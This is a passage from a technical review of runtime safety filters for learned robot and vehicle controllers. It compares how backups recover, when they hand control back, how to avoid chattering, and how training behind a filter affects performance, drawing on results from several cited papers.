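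Neither set of results separates necessary refusals from unnecessary ones. Slower learning under a strict limit could mean that the critic blocked harmless actions, or that the fastest way to learn the task was dangerous.

### Filters that respond to uncertainty

A monitor trained on a world model can also err because the world model is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain danger zone. The world model wrongly predicts that the car would jump from there to a safe place, so the safety filter detects no risk.

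The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks each predict the next latent state, and the filter considers a prediction unreliable when they strongly disagree. It then learns to keep the robot away from both known failures and unreliable predictions. Conformal calibration sets the limit on disagreement using familiar examples rather than hazards, so it only bounds how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how often the filter misses hazards or refuses actions in new but harmless situations.

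Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that UNISafe can both miss danger and intervene too often. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster. UNISafe's networks had all been trained on the same data, so they agreed with one another but were all wrong, and the car crashed. In another simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The networks disagreed so often that UNISafe kept switching to its safety policy, and the arm stalled. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters when the model no longer matched the robot, but it left many episodes unfinished.

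They also tested ACoFi, a 2026 filter by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai that adjusts its threshold during operation. ACoFi becomes more cautious when its safety estimate disagrees with an updated estimate computed one step later. Both estimates rely on the same world model, so they can agree and both be wrong. In the slippery zone, the disagreement stayed at zero for several steps, so the threshold didn't move, and the car crashed.

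The filter that Cao and Bansal propose compares the predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It keeps a record of these errors and, before each action, searches a region around the predicted latent for the most dangerous possibility. If even that one is safe enough, the task policy keeps control. The radius of the region is a quantile of past errors, and the filter adjusts the quantile after every step:

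αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − miss)

Here α is the target share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile, so a smaller αₜ means a larger region and more caution. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit on the radius stops the filter from reacting to latents that correspond to nothing real.

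This lets the filter relax again once predictions improve, whereas a fixed safety margin would keep restricting the task policy. The guarantee is weak, though. With the settings from the robot-arm simulation, it ensures only that, with 95% probability, the error will exceed the radius on at most 47 of 100 steps, and it doesn't bound the number of failures.

In the vase task, this filter had the fewest failures when the world model was in its normal state, and its success rate was comparable to the others. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate. They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures under each of four filters. With delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. Replays can't show stalling,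 because the recorded commands don't change in response to an intervention. Their filter took about 40 ms per check, compared with 17–18 ms for the others, but this was still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Cao and Bansal designed one of the four filters, so the poor results for ACoFi and UNISafe need independent confirmation.

Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more episodes unfinished when the model was off. They attribute this to the task policy, which had never been trained to resume the task after the safety policy pulled the arm back.

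## What the backup does and when it gives control back

The performance lost in a takeover depends on what the backup does and how long it keeps control. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the vehicle's lane and the task policy drives straight at it. The filter has to intervene, and the backup brakes to a stop behind the lorry. The task policy keeps commanding the vehicle to drive forward, and the filter keeps overriding it. The vehicle stays there until someone moves the lorry, even though the next lane is clear.

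### Planning a recovery that makes progress

Dynamic model predictive shielding looks for a way around. Banerjee and colleagues presented it in 2024, in the paper that introduced recovery regret. It uses the same takeover test as ordinary model predictive shielding. If the test fails, a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest score:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here n is the planning depth, rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. Q(sₙ, aₙ) estimates the return from the end of the plan onwards, and the system learns this estimate along with the task policy. The original backup must be able to recover from every state along the plan. The system carries out only the first planned action and then repeats the test. If the planner finds no plan, the original backup acts.

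With γ = 0.9 and three planned steps, the options behind the lorry might score as follows:

| Manoeuvre | Rewards | Estimated return afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | – | – | Excluded (not recoverable) |
| Brake to a stop | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pass on the left | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Pass on the right | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 5.6 |

The two passing manoeuvres earn the same reward over three steps. If roadworks block the right lane further on, the planner can account for them only through the learned estimate. A poor estimate could therefore lead it to choose the wrong manoeuvre, but would not cause a crash, because the first action always leads to a state from which the backup works.

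### How the regret falls with planning depth

Banerjee and colleagues prove a limit on the return lost by taking one planned action a in state s:

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + e

B is the largest error in the learned estimate over the states the system can reach in n steps. The term e is how far the chosen plan's score falls below the best available score, and it shrinks to zero as the planner searches longer.

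The rewards within the plan are exact, so only the final estimate can be wrong, and discounting reduces that error to at most Bγⁿ. The planner may overestimate the value of its chosen plan by up to this amount and underestimate the value of the best plan by up to the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. Recovery regret averages these losses over the states the system visits, so with enough search its bound falls in proportion to γⁿ.

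The bound falls slowly with planning depth when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a five-step plan lowers it by 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. The computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with depth. Halving the error in the learned estimate halves the bound at any depth.

The proof also assumes that the planner can choose the best sequence of actions, but the planner considers only recoverable states. Planning can improve what the vehicle does within this set of states but cannot enlarge the set. No depth of search would therefore get the vehicle across the railway crossing, because it would have to leave the recoverable set on the way.

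### Results on 13 simulated tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks with five seeds each. Five tasks have fixed surroundings. The other eight combine four kinds of moving obstacle with two robots, one that can accelerate in any direction (a double integrator) and one that steers with two driven wheels. In the gate tasks, a circular wall with a small rotating opening surrounds the goal. The double-gate tasks have two such walls, which are thicker in the hardest version. The planner looked five steps ahead.

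| Task | Robot | Takeovers, ordinary | Takeovers, dynamic | Return, ordinary | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | Double integrator | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Single gate | Double integrator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Double gates | Double integrator | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Thick double gates | Double integrator | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
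| Single gate | Two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Double gates | Two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Thick double gates | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The improvement was largest where the ordinary backup undid the robot's progress. At the thick double gates, the ordinary backup pushed the double integrator back out of the first opening, and by the end of training most runs never got past that point. The planner took the robot through instead. At the single gate, the backup hardly ever took over, so planning had little to improve, and the returns were equal. For the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, the difference of 1.1 points is small next to standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.1, so five seeds are too few to show that planning helped.

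Results on the fixed tasks were mixed. The two methods tied on both road tasks, and ordinary shielding did slightly better at driving an underpowered car up a hill (85.1 against 81.2). Dynamic shielding did much better on two obstacle tasks, with returns of 32.7 against 8.6 and 20.2 against −1.8. Neither method had any takeovers in the final tests on those two, so the difference must come from what the task policies learned earlier. A better-trained task policy may also have contributed, along with better recoveries, to the results with moving obstacles. The section on training covers this effect.

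The paper's headline figures are 76% fewer takeovers and 29% higher returns. The 76% matches the table, where the eight moving-obstacle tasks average 21.3 takeovers against 90.4, but the paper's text gives those averages as 24.7 and 124.1, an 80% reduction. The 29% doesn't match the reported returns, which are 65% higher on the moving-obstacle tasks and 41% higher over all 13 tasks. A percentage gain in returns means little when some returns are negative and the tasks score on different scales, so the individual rows of the table are better evidence.

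Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planning depth on the thick double gates with the double integrator. Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five steps ahead, on both takeovers and return. Planning nine steps ahead gave good results earlier in training, but its final performance was the same as with five.

Planning each action took 0.4 seconds on average, using unoptimised code that examined about 1,000 possible states. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would travel 4 m in that time, so a real system would need a faster planner or would have to let the ordinary backup act during planning. The method also needs an exact model with no randomness, so its value outside exact simulations is uncertain.

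### Holding still, retreating or staying close to the command

A planner needs a reward function and a model. Without them, engineers have to choose a simple reaction, such as stopping or backing away. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares four such reactions on a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, without retraining the model.

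The arm carried an object past a charged battery cell. A conductive object that comes close to both terminals at once can short-circuit the cell, but being close to one terminal is harmless. The study counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 mm of both. The filter predicted the object's position three control steps ahead and replaced the arm's command if the prediction broke its distance rule. The replacement was one of the following:

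- holding, which cancels the commanded movement
- retreat, which moves the object in the direction that adds the most clearance
- barrier projection, which looks for the smallest correction that keeps enough clearance
- sampled search, which tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command.

In the main test, the terminals stood 50 mm apart on the object's usual route. These are the results over 192 episodes when the rule was to stay more than 20 mm from at least one terminal:

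| Reaction | Task success | Episodes with a hazard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding lowered task success by 28 percentage points compared with retreat and didn't reduce hazards. The intervention rates suggest this is because an arm that stops at the edge of the forbidden region is still there when the policy repeats its command, so the filter has to block the command again. Retreat moves the object to a place from which the policy can continue.

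Holding position beat retreating in the earlier throughput calculation, which assumed that the backup was in control 30% of the time in both cases. Here that share depended on how the backup reacted, and it was ten times as large with holding as with retreating. An engineer comparing backups should therefore rerun the system with each one instead of reusing the takeover time measured with the old one.

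Barrier projection and sampled search kept the arm working but left far more hazards than retreat did, and their success rates weren't significantly higher. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small correction keeps the object near the boundary, where the next command can bring it too close again. When they let barrier projection use 90% of the remaining clearance in one correction instead of 50%, hazards rose from 10.9% to 17.7% under a rule that combined two distance limits. The policy-library experiments in the section on takeover tests also suggest that always choosing the smallest correction can be risky.

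### Comparing filters across margins

Cao and colleagues also compared three distance rules. The first forbids coming close to both terminals at once, which matches the hazard exactly. The second, a more conventional rule, forbids coming close to either terminal, so it also rules out many harmless positions. The third combines the two, with a separate margin for each.

The comparison between the rules depends heavily on the margin. With retreat as the reaction and a 5 mm margin, hazards occurred in 31.2% of episodes under the both-terminals rule and 8.0% under the either-terminal rule. With margins of 20 mm for the both-terminals rule and 10 mm for the either-terminal rule, hazards fell to 1.6% under each, and task success was 42.7% and 44.3%, respectively. Over the whole range of margins, all three rules offered nearly the same trade-offs between success and hazard. An object on its way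 to both terminals has to approach one of them first, so a wide enough margin around each terminal stops the same dangerous movements.

Testing a rule at too few margins can also make another rule look better by comparison. With terminals 38 mm apart, the combined rule first appeared to beat the either-terminal rule by 2.4 points in task success, but the researchers had tested the either-terminal rule only at margins of 5 and 10 mm. After they added margins in between, the difference fell to 1.6 points and was not significant.

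The comparison of reactions doesn't meet this standard, because it tests each reaction at only one margin per rule. The researchers plotted their main curves of success against hazard only for retreat. Under the either-terminal rule, the 10 mm margin let the object stay 15 mm from both terminals, which the study counts as a hazard. With this rule and margin, sampled search had hazards in 35.9% of episodes, more than with no filter. A wider margin might make the small corrections much safer but lower task success somewhat.

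Further tests also supported retreat, but the size of its advantage changed. When the battery's position varied from episode to episode, the combined rule had a success rate of 54.2% and a hazard rate of 2.1% with holding, 70.3% and 0.5% with retreat, and 74.5% and 2.6% with sampled search. Sampled search is a reasonable choice there if a slightly higher hazard rate is acceptable. With a different policy that carried a bowl, holding reduced success by only about three points compared with no filter but left the hazard rate at 9.4%, while retreat lowered it to between 3.1% and 6.2%.

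Retreat also depends on knowing the object's size. With the either-terminal rule, typical errors of 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%, while typical errors of 10 mm in the object's size raised it to 12.0%. Underestimating the object's size makes every clearance look too large.

All these tests ran in simulation, without an electrical model or a safety proof. The hazard was also small and stationary, with free space around it, unlike the hallway obstacle that repeatedly forced a robot to retreat.

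### When control returns

A backup that reacts well can still lose time by keeping control after the danger has passed. Suppose a takeover lasts 12 seconds, but the takeover test would have accepted the task policy's action after 3 seconds. The last 9 seconds are then due to the hand-back rule. An engineer can measure this delay by running the task policy and the test in the background during takeovers and logging when the test first passes.

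*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that when a task policy proposed an unrecoverable action, the original simplex designs disabled the policy until someone re-enabled it by hand. That makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, because the fault will persist. But when a learned policy misjudges one obstacle and would handle the rest of the route well, keeping it disabled loses a lot of task performance.

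Some newer filters return control to the task policy very early. Ordinary shielding repeats its test at every step, and Kim and colleagues show that gatekeeper returns control as soon as it can certify any stretch of the task policy's path, however short. These rules waste little time under the backup, but the task policy may have control for only an instant before the next takeover.

The Neural Simplex Architecture sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Phan and colleagues offer two versions of the return condition. In the first, the backup returns control if a simulation of the task policy over a fixed number of steps triggers no takeover. They used this version for an artificial pancreas, where the backup switches off the insulin pump. In the second, the backup returns control once the system is far enough from the takeover boundary. They used this version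 for a small rover driving among obstacles.

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and updates its controls every 0.1 seconds. At top speed it needs 0.2 m to stop, and the filter adds 0.21 m for safety and sensor gaps. The backup therefore takes over when the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. It returns control only at 0.81 m, which is the takeover distance plus five steps of travel at top speed.

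A gap this wide can be a problem in tight spaces. The rover is 0.2 m across, so it could never be 0.81 m from both walls in a corridor narrower than about 1.8 m. After one takeover, the backup would stay in control until the rover left the corridor.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total. That is an average of 156 steps, or 15.6 seconds, per run with a takeover. Before any retraining, the task policy's test runs lasted 139 steps on average, so a takeover could double the length of a run. Some of the delay probably comes from the backup itself, which stops, turns to face a random safe direction and drives until it is clear. A few very long takeovers could also have raised the average.

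Phan and colleagues found that the exact look-ahead time or distance made little difference, but they didn't compare their rule with one-way switching. Their performance results are about retraining the task policy during takeovers, which the next section covers.

### A planned return to the task policy

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, did compare hand-back rules directly, using a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The task policy was a neural network that drives from camera images, and the backup was a slower autopilot. All three systems took control away in the same way, by comparing the expected speed and collision risk of the two controllers at that moment. They differed in how they gave it back:

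- The one-way system never returned control.
- The greedy system returned control whenever the task policy had the better score at that moment.
- The planned system simulated the next three stretches of road, with possible changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and returned control if that gave the best expected result.

The planned system scores each choice as

α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision risk − α₃ × switching penalty

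The penalty starts at zero and rises with the number of switches already made. It applies only to decisions about returning control, because a penalty on takeovers could delay one that the car needs. Luo and colleagues set the weights to 1, 1 and 0.5. They allowed hand-backs on main roads, overpasses and freeways but not at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes.

Each system drove each track 30 times. The table gives median travel times and the average number of hand-backs per run.

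| Track | One-way | Greedy | Planned | Hand-backs, greedy | Hand-backs, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Suburb | Never finished | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Freeway | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 | 1.5 |

On the three tracks that the one-way system could finish, planned hand-back cut travel time by 27–39%. The greedy rule cut it by 20–49%, so most of the gain came from returning control at all. Compared with the greedy rule, planning roughly halved the number of hand-backs on two tracks and cut it by over a third on the other two. However, it made the car faster on only two of the four tracks.

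The suburb result shows another risk of one-way switching. The autopilot didn't complete that track in any of its 30 solo runs, so a permanent takeover left the car with a controller that couldn't finish the drive. Nobody had proved this backup safe, and a verified one might have done better.

Planning helped most when the cause of the takeover persisted. Luo and colleagues repeated the drives with a fault that blocked the centre camera at a random moment and never cleared. The greedy system failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, and the planned system failed to finish 6. When the faults came and went, the greedy system had 21 failures and the planned system had 3. A rule based only on the present moment can return control to a policy that will soon need another rescue.

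The planner took 0.94 seconds per decision with the settings used in the tests. That would be too slow for starting a takeover, but a late hand-back only delays the car, since the backup is already driving. With a search four times as long, the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average travel time rose from 197 to 231 seconds.

Later designs change both the recovery and the hand-back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup keeps control until it has had time to stabilise the system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shortens the recovery by checking several backups and choosing the one that recovers fastest among those that can guarantee safety. It can switch to another backup as the situation changes.

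### Chattering and separate thresholds

Returning control too readily causes chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose the vehicle is stuck behind a lorry moving at 10 m/s. The task policy drives at 12 m/s and the backup at 8 m/s (ignoring the time it takes to change speed). The backup takes over when the gap falls below 20 m. If it returns control as soon as the gap is back to 20 m, the controllers can swap at every update. At ten updates a second, that is up to 600 switches a minute.

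One remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking and returning control. If the backup returns control only when the gap is w metres wider than it was at takeover, the gap takes w/2 seconds to widen and w/2 seconds to narrow again. Each cycle lasts w seconds and contains two switches, which gives 120/w switches a minute.

Another remedy is a minimum hold time. The table compares the two remedies. Its last column gives the distance the vehicle loses if the lorry turns off just after a takeover begins.

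| Hand-back rule | Switches per minute | Largest gap | Distance lost if the lorry turns off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 m | Up to 600 | About 20 m | Almost none |
| At 24 m | 30 | 24 m | Almost none |
| At 32 m | 10 | 32 m | Almost none |
| After at least 5 seconds | 12 | 30 m | 20 m |

The average speed is 10 m/s under every rule while the lorry is ahead, so wider thresholds worsen only the following distance. The hold time also keeps the vehicle at 8 m/s for five seconds even when the road is clear. But a hold time always ends, whereas a distance threshold may never allow a hand-back in a place like the rover's corridor.

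Stability theory gives a minimum for the hold time. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires each controller to run for at least τ steps, where

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

As a controller settles, a deviation may at first grow by a factor of up to κ, and the bound on it is then multiplied by ρ at every step. With κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, the hold time has to be at least 16 steps to ensure that each controller reduces the deviation it started with. Repeated switching then can't build up ever larger swings.

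This result assumes that all the controllers are stable, and it guarantees only that the state stays within bounds, not that the system avoids obstacles. In split control, nobody has proved the task policy safe, so the hold time should apply only to the backup. A hold time on the task policy would prevent the backup from taking over when the system might need it to.

### Looking several steps ahead

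Filters that correct actions can also chatter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace this to the objective of the usual predictive filter, which plans a safe path at each step but minimises only the first correction along it. The controller can therefore bring the system very close to a limit before the filter makes a large correction, and then steer it straight back.

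Such rapid changes can also threaten safety. Engineers usually build the model from smoother motion, so its error bounds may not hold when commands change this quickly.

The multi-step filter minimises the corrections over the next M steps together:

w₀‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖²

Here π(xⱼ) is the action that the task policy would take at step j, uⱼ is the filter's action, and wⱼ is the weight on that step. The filter predicts the task policy's actions by simulating the policy on the model.

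Suppose the vehicle has to be 0.4 m/s slower after four steps of 0.1 seconds. It can brake at 4 m/s² in the last step or at 1 m/s² in all four. The one-step filter waits, because the first correction is then zero. The four-step filter, with equal weights, minimizes the sum of the squared corrections over all four steps. That sum is 16 for waiting and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for gentle braking, so this filter starts braking at once.

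On a small Crazyflie 2.0 drone, a filter with M = 10 reduced the average size of the oscillations near the limit by 78%, from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Oscillation size measures smoothness, so this result doesn't show how much task performance the drone regained. The filter also intervenes earlier as M grows, which can shrink the filter-inactive set even as the motion becomes smoother.

The safety constraints are the same as in the one-step filter, so the guarantee holds even if the filter mispredicts the task policy's future actions, as long as the model's error bounds hold. The corrections may be poor in that case, however. They also take more computation, because the filter has to run the task policy M times in simulation before each action.

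A simpler approach is to penalise every change in the command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an earlier filter for miniature racing cars did this successfully, but they argue against it for general use because it also alters fast commands that are safe.

Smoothing the sensor signals before they reach the filter can be much worse. In tests in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), this removed all chattering, but every run was unsafe, and the system overshot the safety boundary by an average of 176 m. The smoothing delayed the signals so much that the command no longer appeared in the filter's safety condition, and the filter could not influence the system. The paper's own method, which builds memory into the barrier condition instead, produced smooth commands, but one version was safe in only 92% of runs because its smoothing delayed full braking.

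## Whether training removes the loss

Engineers can also leave the filter and the backup unchanged and train the task policy with the filter switched on, so that the policy learns where the limits are. In principle, this removes all of the avoidable loss except the part caused by the filter blocking safe actions. But training may end too early, and a badly chosen penalty for takeovers can itself reduce performance.

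### Treating the filter as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues start by considering reinforcement learning with a filter running. When the task policy proposes action a in state s, the system executes φ(s, a), which is either a or the filter's replacement. The algorithm then observes a reward and a next state, so it can treat the filter as part of the environment, like friction or gravity.

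They prove three things about training behind a perfect filter, which blocks exactly those actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set:

- The system never fails during training, whatever the task policy proposes.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- The best policy in the filtered environment, run behind the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

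The proof of the last claim compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the highest expected return V from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For the best safe policy, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Its possible outputs φ(s, a) are therefore exactly the safe actions, so both equations maximize over the same actions. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal in every state of the largest safe set.

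A clumsy recovery therefore doesn't reduce the return once the policy is fully trained. Suppose that driving straight on is unsafe, the backup's braking leads to a return of 2, and a swerve leads to 10. A policy that keeps proposing to drive straight gets 2. A fully trained policy proposes the swerve, which the filter allows, and gets 10. It would still get 10 if the backup's braking led to a return of 0.

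The backup controller still has to be strong enough to keep the system inside the largest safe set. A weaker one, such as the gentle brake, makes the filter intervene early, and training doesn't recover the performance lost this way.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that takeovers will stop. If braking is the best action, the task policy gets the same reward whether it brakes itself or drives on and lets the backup brake.

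The other conditions are that training starts from safe states, that the algorithm still tries the relevant actions often enough with the filter running, and that the filter always responds the same way in the same state. A hand-back rule with separate thresholds breaks the last condition because its response depends on whether a takeover is already under way. Engineers can fix this by telling the task policy which controller is active. A filter that adjusts its threshold or proves new states safe during training also breaks the condition, and engineers would have to freeze it for the final stage of training.

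### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated benchmarks, with five seeds each. In the Goal task, a two-wheeled car drives to a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the car gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

They trained the task policy with SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm that can reuse old data, behind two kinds of filter. The rollout-based filter uses the same test as model predictive shielding, in which a learned backup must bring the car safely to a near standstill within 100 steps. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car is safe. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which limits the expected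 total cost of violations.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because its network was sometimes wrong, but fewer than both baselines. On the Goal task, both filtered policies ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO's return was well below theirs after the same amount of training and caught up only after much more. On the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the highest final return, while the other three ended with roughly equal returns. Oh et al. suggest that the filter helped there by keeping the training data to useful laps, since high speeds near the wall cause many crashes.

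These results show that filtering doesn't have to lower the final return. They don't show that the remaining loss was zero, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks and a baseline that learned poorly is easy to match. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, since both relied on learned components.

The comparison of learning speed also leaves out the training needed to build the filters. Their backup trained for 2 million steps, while the task policies trained for 100,000 on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The extra training is worthwhile if engineers can reuse the filter for many tasks, which they can as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same. The count of zero violations likewise covers only the training of the task policy.

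### When the filter refuses safe routes

Most real filters certify only part of the largest safe set. For these filters, the same argument shows only that the trained policy is the best among policies restricted to actions the filter allows.

Suppose a robot receives 10 points for reaching a goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. A safe route takes four steps, so it is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. The filter wrongly blocks this route, and whenever the robot tries it, the backup returns the robot to its starting point. Another route takes eight steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30.

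| Situation | Return |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy keeps trying the short route | 0 |
| Policy trained behind the filter takes the long route | 4.30 |
| Filter accepts the short route | 6.56 |

Training recovers 4.30 points. No amount of training can recover the remaining 2.26, about a third of the best safe return, because the policy can never complete the short route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes would be worth 9.61 and 9.23, so being unable to complete the short route would reduce the return by only 4%. If the short route really were dangerous, 4.30 would be the best safe return and training would recover all of it.

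With a hard switch that accepts every action that keeps the system in the certified set, training can close the whole gap between the best certified policy and the observed one (the second gap in the section on measurement). With a barrier filter, the best achievable performance is lower, because the filter limits acceleration even well inside the certified set. A trained policy can avoid being corrected there, but it still can't accelerate as much as a hard switch would allow.

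Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, recorded an extreme case in which one of the filters intervened at practically every step of a simulated 3D spacecraft docking task. Policies trained with this filter docked in 3% of episodes. Policies trained without any filter docked in 80% of episodes when flying unfiltered, but in only 3% when the researchers switched this filter on. The filter made docking almost impossible, whatever the task policy did.

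When the return plateaus, more training may therefore help if the policy still triggers takeovers that lower the return. If recovery regret is close to zero and the return is still below that of a known safe controller, the more likely cause is that the filter is blocking actions.

### How takeovers slow learning down

The theorem describes the end of training, but a poor backup can prevent training from getting there. Suppose a robot needs ten accepted actions to get through a doorway, and the untrained policy proposes an acceptable action half the time. The robot gets through in 20 steps on average if the backup holds it in place after each refusal, but needs 2,046 if the backup sends it back to the start, even if the trip back takes only one step.

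Once the policy has learned which actions pass, it needs ten steps with either backup. But a policy that succeeds only once in about 2,000 steps may see too few successes to learn from. The double-gate tests by Banerjee and colleagues, where the ordinary backup kept undoing the robot's progress, fit this pattern.

A filter also changes which actions the policy gets to try. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of dealing with an unsafe proposal:

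- **Replacement** executes another action, which can be the backup's or a random safe one.
- **Projection** executes the safe action closest to the proposal.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among safe actions in the first place.

Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted range, so the policy tries actions on that edge far more often than those inside it. If the vehicle may not accelerate, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all produce the same motion and the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward the smallest. Replacing unsafe proposals with a fixed backup's action similarly overuses that action. Replacing them with random safe actions spreads the experience more evenly but also makes the driving more aimless.

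Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place. They used ten seeds and five learning algorithms, two of which were versions of the same algorithm, and gave every method the same certified set. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. They found that projection tended to leave the quadrotor close to the boundary, where few safe actions remained for the next step.

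Their masking method for continuous actions had a different weakness. It requires the range of permitted actions to have the same centre as the full range. If the vehicle can command anything from −8 to 8 m/s² and every action from −8 to 2 is safe, the mask permits only −2 to 2, so it also removes safe braking harder than 2 m/s². The result for masking is therefore weak evidence about masks that can represent the permitted actions exactly, such as masks over a short list of discrete actions.

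### Training with the filter switched on

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares training behind a filter with training freely and adding the filter later. In its experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so no safe controller could follow it exactly. The maximum possible return was 250.

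The full method made three changes to training. It filtered every action, subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction, and started every episode from a state the filter could certify. The penalty was a weight multiplied by the squared size of the correction. The policies learned through PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that learns only from data produced by the current policy. The table gives average returns, excluding all penalties, over five training seeds and 100 starting states.

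| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Full method, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Full method, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Full method, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Full method, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered the return from 222.1 to 200.2. Part of that drop was necessary, because the unfiltered flights broke the limits. Training with the filter raised the filtered return to 214.1, a gain of 7%. However, a policy trained without the filter but penalized for violations reached 210.3. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about the limits, which did not require training with the filter, and the remaining 3.8 points are small compared with standard deviations of about 14.

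The full method had clearer advantages during training. The quadrotor broke a limit on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the unpenalised baseline. Some violations remained because the filter's limits were slightly soft. The method also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the method took roughly twice as long to reach that return in this simulator. Saving steps matters more on a real machine or in a slow simulator.

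The pattern was similar when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie drone. Over five flights each, the average return, out of a maximum of 375, was 263.5 for the baseline without a penalty for violations, 311.7 for the baseline with one, and 316.1 for the full method.

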